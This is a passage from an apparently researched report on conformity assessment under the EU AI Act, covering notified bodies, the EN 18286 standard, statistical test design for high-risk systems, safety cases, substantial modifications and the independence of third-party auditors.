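Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body with its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. It must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This rules out simultaneous applications, but not applying to another body after a refusal. Notified bodies must report refusals to the authority that designated them, so an authority may notice a provider that applies to one body after another, even if the provider's customers do not.

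The body's powers go well beyond reading documents:

- **Data:** where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
- **Tests:** it can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model:** it can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.
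- **Premises:** after approval it audits the provider periodically and may visit the places where staff design and test the system.

If the training data fail the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, and the assessment body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. The body that assesses the X-ray software also has all these powers, so it can insist on a good deal more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can. Its powers are weakest over the model itself, which it can access only as a last resort and after justifying its request.

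A provider that passes the assessment receives a certificate, which is valid for up to four years for a listed use and up to five years for a regulated product. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

Normally the provider chooses and pays the notified body, an arrangement that critics of private assessment dislike. The amended Act makes an exception for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment and is not part of a regulated product, responsibility for the assessment lies with the AI Office, which supervises AI for the Commission. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work immediately if it performs badly.

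### Finding a notified body

Member states designate notified bodies, and the Commission lists them in an online database, NANDO. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but the list of categories that now defines what each body may assess became law only in July 2026. The list has separate codes for types of product, for the three kinds of biometric system and for technologies such as image processing or text processing. "Agentic AI" falls under emerging technologies. A provider therefore can't tell from the total number of designated bodies how many may assess its system. A maker of emotion-recognition software, for example, needs a body whose designation covers both that use and the technology behind it.

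Bodies that already assess medical devices and other regulated products can examine AI requirements under their existing designation if the authority has checked their independence and competence against the Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for their products take effect. Where sector law allows it, they can submit a single application for designation under both laws.

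### Presumption of conformity and the first standard

The presumption of conformity helps a provider because an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it. Without a cited standard, the provider has to make the whole case for conformity in its own documentation and can't be sure that the authority will accept it.

So far there is one such standard for AI, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* records. It covers Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". It specifies how the company with the CV tool should organise and document the work, but not how large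 a gap between men and women is acceptable or how to measure one.

Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity to AI *systems* that conform to a standard, and only for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. That section ends at Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's request for the standards also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, following EN 18286 creates a presumption for the small part of Article 11 that it covers, but none for Article 17, the standard's main subject.

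The July amendment supports a more generous reading. It directs the Commission to request standards that facilitate "presumption of conformity" with the requirements and obligations in Sections 2 *and* 3. But lawmakers left the wording of Article 40(1) as it was. Another oddity is that the Commission's checklist for reviewing draft standards includes the criterion that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. In practice, an authority is unlikely to challenge a provider for following a standard that the Commission has cited for this purpose. A careful provider should still keep evidence that it meets each point of Article 17, in case a court reads the text literally.

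Two other presumptions apply without an AI standard. If the company trains and tests its CV tool on data that reflect the setting where employers will use it, the law presumes that the tool meets Article 10(4)'s requirement to take that setting into account. Systems that satisfy certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### The missing standards and the biometric provider

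CEN and CENELEC are still writing the other standards, which cover risk management, data quality and bias, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, and conformity assessment itself. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the Commission's staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

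A missing standard means more work and less certainty for most providers, and it also determines which assessment route a biometric provider must follow. With no cited standards for accuracy, data or human oversight, a company selling face-recognition software for shops would have to use a notified body.

A provider that has followed only EN 18286 has a weak case for using internal control under Article 43(1). The provider must have used harmonised standards to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, and EN 18286 contributes almost nothing to that. A lawyer could argue that following EN 18286 in full is enough, because it is the only harmonised standard there is. Article 43(1) refers to a provider that "has applied harmonised standards" without adding that they must cover every requirement, whereas the rule for regulated products says "all requirements". A company that relied on this argument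 and lost would have put a system on the market without the assessment the law requires.

The safer plan is to prepare for assessment under Annex VII and treat internal control as a possibility if the standards arrive in time. Common specifications would also make internal control an option, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance creates no presumption of conformity and does not change which assessment route a provider can use.

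### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research, this was because the standards were missing and member states were behind in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

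The date a high-risk system goes on the market matters because the rules are not retroactive. If the company puts its CV tool on the market in November 2027, it needs no conformity assessment unless it later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An employer who buys a screening tool in 2028 should therefore ask when it first went on sale, because a missing CE mark might mean that the provider broke the law or only that the tool went on sale before the rules applied.

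### Is self-assessment good enough?

Self-assessment is cheaper, especially for a small company that would otherwise pay for an outside audit before earning anything from its product. It also avoids a queue for outside assessment. If every system that screens CVs, marks exams or scores credit needed a notified body, a new profession would have to assess them all at about the same time, and would probably do it badly. The provider also knows things an outsider would take weeks to learn, such as which data it threw away and which fixes did not work. The RIOT researchers assessed a system they had rebuilt themselves, and their tests still exposed weaknesses.

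Unlike those researchers, a provider has a product to sell. A company that has spent two years on a CV tool chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result as its launch date approaches. It also decides whether the tool is high-risk. The share of unsound systems that pass, *u* in the earlier calculation, therefore depends on each provider's honesty and skill, which a buyer cannot observe. A buyer also cannot tell from the declaration whether the company tested thoroughly or just filled in the forms.

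The best argument for the AI Act's approach is that it provides for fines and withdrawal, which are two of the usual conditions for accepting a maker's declaration. But both depend on somebody noticing the failure. Parents notice when a toy breaks, but a woman whom the CV tool ranks twenty-first gets the same rejection as the other unsuccessful applicants, and the employer never meets her. Such errors show up only in statistics, which the provider and the employer hold.

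Internal control is thus weakest where many people each suffer a small harm that they cannot see, as is clearly the case in employment. Employers should therefore ask for the test results behind the declaration, and authorities should examine some files without waiting for a complaint. Notified bodies are not the obvious remedy in 2027, because they will be few and inexperienced.

### Industry's part in writing the standards

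Experts rather than legislators draft the standards that will determine much of what the Act means in practice. They work in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that big technology companies dominate the committee, that its minutes are secret, and that the public cannot find out whom its members represent.

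In its reply, the Commission defended industry's central role. Turning a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into a procedure that a laboratory can repeat requires people who have built and tested such systems, and companies are the main users of the resulting procedures. A survey within JTC 21 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). EU grants help pay for such participation, and ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

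The survey figure offers limited reassurance. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the complaint had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot use it to check affiliations. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The Commission acknowledges that the publicly funded groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

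The Commission has some control. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. Once it has cited one, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. But the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and in AI that content often includes a choice about other people's rights. Engineers can decide how to measure the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is not an engineering question, and a company that sells screening tools has an interest in the answer.

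The European Ombudsman closed its inquiry into the Commission on 25 November without finding maladministration, as the record published with the European Commission (2026) reply shows. Two days later, the Ombudsman still announced a request for more openness, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman noted that the EU's highest court had ruled in favour of public access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided about minutes or lists of participants. Publishing the minutes and participants' affiliations would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whose preferences a threshold reflects. The general rules may also change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation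 on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

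## Testing the system, and testing it again when it changes

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but no adopted standard sets that level. When the European Commission asked for standards, it explained that "accuracy" meant the system's capability to do the task its makers designed it for, so the word does not mean the percentage of right answers here. To test that capability, somebody has to choose a measure, a set of cases and a pass mark.

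### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) separates four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what threshold to accept. Its example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claims "99.8% accuracy", but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" every time could score about as well.

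An invented example shows how each choice can change the verdict. Two programs examine 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. Program A flags 60 melanomas and 50 harmless moles. Program B flags 95 melanomas and 900 harmless moles.

| Metric | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 99% | 91% |
| Recall | Share of melanomas that the program flags | 60% | 95% |
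| Precision | Share of flagged moles that are melanomas | 55% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles | 80% | 93% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 57% | 17% |

A has the better accuracy, precision and F1 score, and B has the better recall and balanced accuracy. The F1 score and balanced accuracy are both common ways to combine several results into one, yet they rank A and B differently. A developer can make the judgement explicit by counting each missed melanoma as *w* false alarms. A's errors then equal 40*w* + 50 false alarms and B's equal 5*w* + 900, so B is better if missing a melanoma is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that choosing any such number means assuming one can weigh a patient's death against a clinic's efficiency at all. Still, an assessor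 can dispute a stated weight of 24 more easily than a preference left implicit in an F1 score.

The test data can reverse the result too. A developer short of melanoma photographs might test on 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles. On that set, A is right 80% of the time and B 93%, so B is now more accurate, although neither program has changed. B's precision on the same set is 91%, but in the clinic nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. Other faults are harder to spot. If photographs of one patient appear in both the training data and the test data, the score will be too high. A test set with the right proportions of women and of black patients may still include hardly any black women.

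The threshold depends on what the program is used for. A program that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists, but a lower score may be enough for one that supplements visits to a family doctor. Suppose a hospital requires 90% recall. B found 95 of 100 melanomas, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. B passes if the hospital considers only the measured recall of 95%, but fails if the hospital requires the whole interval to be above 90%.

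Annex IV of the Act requires providers to justify their metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure but leave the choices to providers. This is probably unavoidable, since no single number could suit both a system that assesses moles and one that screens CVs. But an assessor who checks only the provider's arithmetic misses the most important part, which is whether the provider's choices are justified.

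### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that its X-ray software misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs. If the true miss rate is *p*, and the test cases are independent and representative, the software has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* collapsed lungs without a miss. To keep that chance at or below 5% for software that is not good enough, the hospital needs

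*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Quality engineers call this the success-run theorem. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a study of AI that inspects medical implants in factories, give 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
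| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 95% describes the test, not the software. Software with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time, so *u*, the share of unsound systems that pass, is at most 5% for such software. How confident the hospital should be in the software after a pass still depends on how confident it was before the test.

Only X-rays that show a collapsed lung count towards the 299. If one in 200 does, the hospital has to go through about 60,000 to find enough.

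If the hospital allows one failure, it needs 473 cases instead of 299. The extra work can be worthwhile, because allowing none rejects a lot of good software. A program that misses only 0.1% of collapsed lungs has a 26% chance of failing the 299-case test, but an 8% chance of failing the 473-case test. The hospital must choose the rule in advance. If it plans 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, software with a 1% miss rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

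A system that passes every test may also fail more often than the result suggests. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.994%, or about 994 failures in 100,000 uses.

Making claims about separate groups requires many more test cases. Three hundred cases without a failure, spread evenly over ten groups of patients, give 30 per group, too few to rule out a 9% failure rate in any one of them. To support the 1% claim for each group, the hospital needs 299 cases from each, or 2,990 in all. If it wants 95% confidence that all ten claims are true together, a standard correction raises this to 528 per group, or 5,280 in all. A random sample would need about 15,000 cases to include 299 from a group that makes up 2% of patients, so testers usually have to recruit patients from small groups deliberately.

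Real failures are often scarce. Zanon Diaz and colleagues report that good practice in implant factories is to use a test sample in which 25–50% of the items are defective, adding artificial defects if there are too few real ones. If artificial defects are used, the formula supports a claim only about defects like them. The researchers also suggest running the software on the production line for two or three months with its outputs hidden, while people continue to inspect everything. A hospital could do the same with X-ray software and get test cases from its own scanners and patients.

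### A worked assessment: emotion recognition

The software in the RIOT art installation sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Autischer and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 60%, and their first version reached 53.88%. Further tests showed that this figure had hidden the model's low confidence. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was only about 27%, barely above the 25% for random guessing.

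The researchers replaced the model with a much larger one, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68.19% and confidence to 78.7%. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and it ranged from nearly 70% for white faces to 62% for African-American ones. The researchers found these gaps acceptable, but the paper states no limit for them. Accuracy was 54.89% for blurred images and only 45.61% for people aged 70 or over.

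They still passed the system. They accepted the result for older people because they could not find more photographs and older visitors are not the installation's main audience. They write that other settings would require a fix before certification. They accepted the result for blurred images because the installation can control image quality.

The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the researchers changed the test photographs along with the model. The old model scored 51.29% on one collection of photographs and 60.80% on another, so it would have passed the 60% minimum if they had tested it only on the second. The higher confidence isn't clearly an improvement either. A model that is right 68% of the time should be about 68% confident on average, so a figure of 78.7% suggests overconfidence if it covers all the model's answers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI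 Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks for the Act's requirements, including one for whether confidence matches performance.

Autischer and colleagues caution that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so it creates no presumption of conformity, and that completing it is not the conformity assessment the Act requires. Completing it also does not settle whether a particular use is legal. For example, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

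### The argument that only statistical testing counts

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that assessing AI without statistical testing creates a "false illusion of trust". A programmer can often explain why a hand-written rule will work, but training a model with millions of parameters gives no such assurance. A model that handles three or four similar cases correctly may fail on a case that lies between them. Nobody can predict from the design or the training data how often this will happen, so Nessler and colleagues say it has to be measured, as researchers measure a drug's effect in a randomised trial.

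They call the quality they want to measure "functional trustworthiness", and an assessment of it needs three elements:

- **A definition of the cases** that is precise enough for independent experts to agree on how to draw a random sample. For X-ray software, it would include the type of machine, the position of the patient and the patients' ethnicity.
- **Minimum performance requirements** that follow from an analysis of what could go wrong.
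- **A test on fresh, randomly drawn cases** about which no information has reached the developers.

The last element rules out a fixed set of official test images. Nessler and colleagues argue that once a certificate depended on those images, nobody could be sure that information about them had not leaked into training. They also argue that only a test of the finished model can show whether it is fair, and they therefore reject the idea that "representative" training data makes it so.

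The Act starts from a system's "intended purpose", which is much looser than the definition a tester needs. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, providers must describe this purpose clearly and unambiguously. A purpose such as "sorting chest X-rays by urgency in hospitals" is clear enough, but a tester would still not know which hospitals to sample.

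Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which has its own approach to certifying AI, so the authors had a stake in the subject. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely it follows these principles. Doms and the other authors were also criticising a draft of the Act. The final version does require tests against thresholds set in advance, but not random sampling.

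Evidence of careful work, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can't replace a measurement. But for some harms a random sample can't provide that measurement either, so an assessor has to use other evidence.

### What random sampling cannot reach

Testing for rare harms requires very large samples. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a tester would need about three million cases without a failure, and the vendor would probably replace the software before the tester could collect them.

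The cases a system handles can also change after the test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. The original results are still correct for the patients in the test, but they no longer show how well the software sorts the patients now arriving.

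Sometimes people change the cases on purpose. A random sample of last year's CVs may contain none with hidden text to raise the applicant's score, but if one applicant publishes a trick that works, hundreds may use it the following week. Nessler and colleagues accept that random sampling cannot measure the risk from such manipulation, because an attacker looks for inputs outside the normal range.

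They see a similar problem with chatbots. A tester can sample typical first questions, but a user who dislikes an answer will rephrase the question until the chatbot gives a different answer, and nobody can list all the conversations that might follow. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, are even harder to sample. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. Each action affects what the agent has to deal with next, so the tester has to sample whole sequences of actions. A test of 299 recruitment rounds is possible, but its result may not carry over to an employer with different software and different applicants.

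### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have long faced harms too rare to count. One of their answers is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. The Fraunhofer catalogue that Autischer and colleagues used also turns evidence into arguments, but it is organised around general requirements.

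For the X-ray software, the main claim might be that the software ranks the patient too low and the patient then waits more than four hours for a radiologist in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases of collapsed lung. To test this directly, the hospital would need 14,978 cases of collapsed lung without a failure. The vendor could instead support two smaller claims: that the software misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, and that fewer than 2% of low-ranked X-rays wait more than four hours. Samples of 299 collapsed lungs and 149 low-ranked X-rays, with no failures in either, would be enough for these, and 1% of 2% is the 1 in 5,000 in the main claim.

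This shortcut works only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the hospital uses a portable scanner at night, when its images are worse and the wait is longest. The cases the software misses could then be the same ones that wait, and the true rate could be close to 1%, fifty times what the vendor claimed. A good safety case states the assumption so that an assessor can challenge it, and supports it with evidence, such as separate results for the portable scanner.

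Safety cases are especially useful for agents because the argument can rely on what an agent cannot do. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the language model that drives it. If a recruitment agent has no permission to send email, an inspector can confirm this from its configuration. The claim that no applicant gets a rejection without human approval then depends much less on how the model responds to unusual prompts.

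The weakness of a safety case is that the maker usually writes it, and a fluent argument can hide missing evidence. There is also no agreed formula for combining test results, inspections and expert opinion. A reader should look for claims without evidence and ask what result would have made the vendor abandon the main claim. If a tester could have drawn a random sample, as with X-ray software, a safety case without one deserves little confidence.

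### When a change voids the result

A test result may no longer hold after retraining, a change to the cut-off score or a move to a new scanner. Nessler and colleagues point out that any change to a trained model can make some answers better and others worse, so only a new test can measure the effect. For example, a new version might find 96 collapsed lungs where the old one found 95, but miss three that the old one found.

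Frequent updates require more testing. A vendor that releases a version every month and tests each on 299 fresh cases needs 3,588 cases a year. Bad versions can still pass. If all twelve had a miss rate of 1%, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then legally counts as a new one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, adds that under EU product guidance the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This helps a lift manufacturer more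 than an AI developer, because retraining a model can change any of its answers, whereas a new lift door does not weaken the cable.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department begins using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it staff attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is likely to be a substantial modification, and it would make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Other changes are harder to classify:

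- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies.
- HR retrains it on the past year's applications.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on the vendor's own settings screen.

In the last case, nobody has changed any code or training data, yet the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates may be quite different afterwards. Whether the law treats the system as modified and whether its results have changed can therefore have different answers. The vendor could prevent much of this problem by testing all the settings it intends to allow before sale and blocking the others. CERRE wants the AI Office to issue guidelines with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

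A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. The Act states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes. Providers therefore have a reason to make their plans broad, and CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a "strategic choice". But an assessor cannot evaluate a plan that says only "we may install a better model". A useful plan specifies which part will change, what data the provider will use, which tests each new version must pass, and what result would stop the release.

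Ferrario argues that an updated system is still the same system only if it has the same function, the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the same measured performance on them. In his emergency-room example, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The provider insists that the system is still the same, but by Ferrario's criteria it is not, unless the provider had planned for these changes. He also finds that the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The provider in his example has sold licences to twelve institutions, and engineers at one hospital have modified their copy, so the other institutions may learn very little from a test at that hospital.

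A test result can become outdated even when nobody changes the system that was tested. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risks of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarms for patients on the ward, with looser limits for those at low risk. The first program's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm program was validated with the old estimates, so its alarms may now be less reliable. The combination may have become more dangerous, although neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

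### When a supplier replaces the underlying model

Suppose the CV-screening tool sends each CV to a general-purpose language model that another company runs, and that company switches to a newer model. The tool's own code is the same, but a different model now assesses the applicants, so the old test results are no longer good evidence. The newer model may be more capable in general and still shortlist a smaller share of the women who apply.

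CERRE says that whether such a switch is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A cautious provider of the tool would assume that it is, unless the plan covered the switch and the new version has passed the planned tests. To learn of the switch in time, the provider needs a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before any change. But suppliers eventually retire old models, so a buyer should ask what the vendor will do when the tested version is no longer available.

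Some agents can change without an update because they store memories and adjust to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This seems right, because a provider has to know how an agent has changed to tell whether the change was within the provider's plan. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

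### Certificate validity and monitoring after sale

A notified body can extend a certificate beyond its first four or five years only after reassessing the system. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time. Under the Annex VII procedure, a provider must inform the notified body of any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

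The CV tool falls under internal control, so it has no certificate that could expire. The provider decides whether a change to the tool is substantial, and it saves money if it decides the change is not. An authority may disagree later, but only if it finds out about the change.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems for as long as they are in use, partly with data from deployers. This requirement covers even models that never change after sale. Zanon Diaz and colleagues say such monitoring will be new to makers of medical devices, who generally do not have to revalidate pass/fail inspections unless a problem appears.

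Monitoring has its own sample-size problem. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray that the software sorts, so the hospital can find out about every miss. Suppose it sees five collapsed lungs a week and the software's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The hospital would then expect six or seven misses in three months instead of three. But even at the old rate, chance would produce six or more misses in about one three-month period in nine, so the hospital could easily overlook the change. A provider that combined the figures from twelve such hospitals would expect 78 misses instead of 39, which is hard to mistake for chance. Being able to pool figures is a good reason to make the provider responsible for monitoring, as long as its customers report their misses.

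The CV tool is much harder to monitor because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The provider can track whether the shortlisting rates for men and women diverge, or whether the CVs start to differ from those in the test. These are useful warnings, but they don't measure how often the tool is wrong. An employer could estimate that by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, but few will pay for it unless someone requires it.

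## Choosing an assessor and giving it enough access

A test on 299 collapsed lungs protects a hospital only if a competent assessor runs it and reports every miss. An assessor that hopes for more work from the vendor may leave out a few bad results, and one that never sees the training data can't tell whether the test patients were in it. The share of unsound systems that pass, *u* in the earlier calculation, therefore depends on who selects and pays the assessor, what the assessor may see, how long it has, what it knows and whether it may publish. There is little evidence from AI on how much these choices matter, and the best evidence comes from a field experiment on factories in India.

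### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules for auditors were strict. Every team needed members with degrees in relevant sciences, the regulator recertified teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples would have cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

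Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for two years. Of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, 240 stayed under the old rules and 233, chosen at random, came under new ones:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
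- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose reports best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

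Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found 59% of particle readings over the limit. Across all pollutants, the re-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, while the share auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher.

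The new rules cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. If all the auditors' errors favoured the factories, auditors passed about 65% of the readings over the limit under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. These figures are approximate, since pollution can change between an audit and a re-check, but they are close to the 60% and 10% assumed earlier for a lax and a strict assessment. When auditors reported that a reading was within the limit, they were right about 66% of the time under the old rules and about 92% under the new ones.

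The difference was not due to better auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and under the new rules the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut to over 70% of readings more than ten times the limit, but to fewer than 10% of readings less than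 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the re-checkers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

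### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment need no new technology, so they could be used for AI audits almost unchanged. But an AI auditor may take weeks to learn how a company works, while a Gujarat auditor spent about a day at a plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. The random draw would also have to be limited to assessors who understand the system, and for X-ray software there might be only a handful.

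Re-checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories, whose emissions change from day to day. If the vendor keeps a copy of the tested version, a second laboratory can run the same images through the same software and should get the same answers. Re-checks are much harder when the auditor's finding is a judgement, for example that a company's staff feel free to report problems. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, and there would be no measurement to show which of them should get the accuracy bonus.

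One way to check such auditors is to plant faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar contract, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An oversight body could, for example, have a company remove a safety filter from one test copy of a system, or an approval from a set of release records. The share of planted faults that auditors missed would directly estimate how often they overlook real faults of the same kind.

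Re-checks also deter cheating less when each auditor completes few audits. If each report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, compared with 36% for an auditor who falsifies two. Few AI auditors complete ten large audits a year, so an overseer would have to re-check a much larger share of their reports to deter cheating equally well.

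Gujarat's audit scheme had two other features that are mostly missing in AI. First, the state had numerical limits and a regulator that cut off plants' electricity, so an honest report had consequences. An honest report that a CV-screening tool shortlists far fewer women has no such effect unless somebody has set a limit and will enforce it. Second, the audits were compulsory. Even so, about 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year, and there are signs that especially dirty plants were among them. Under a voluntary scheme, companies with something to hide can decline to be audited.

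### Who pays, and how to keep the auditor independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its lead author works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which has an interest in the idea's success. The paper reports that philanthropists and the AI companies themselves now pay for most assessments. Other possible sources of funding include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on any of them, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

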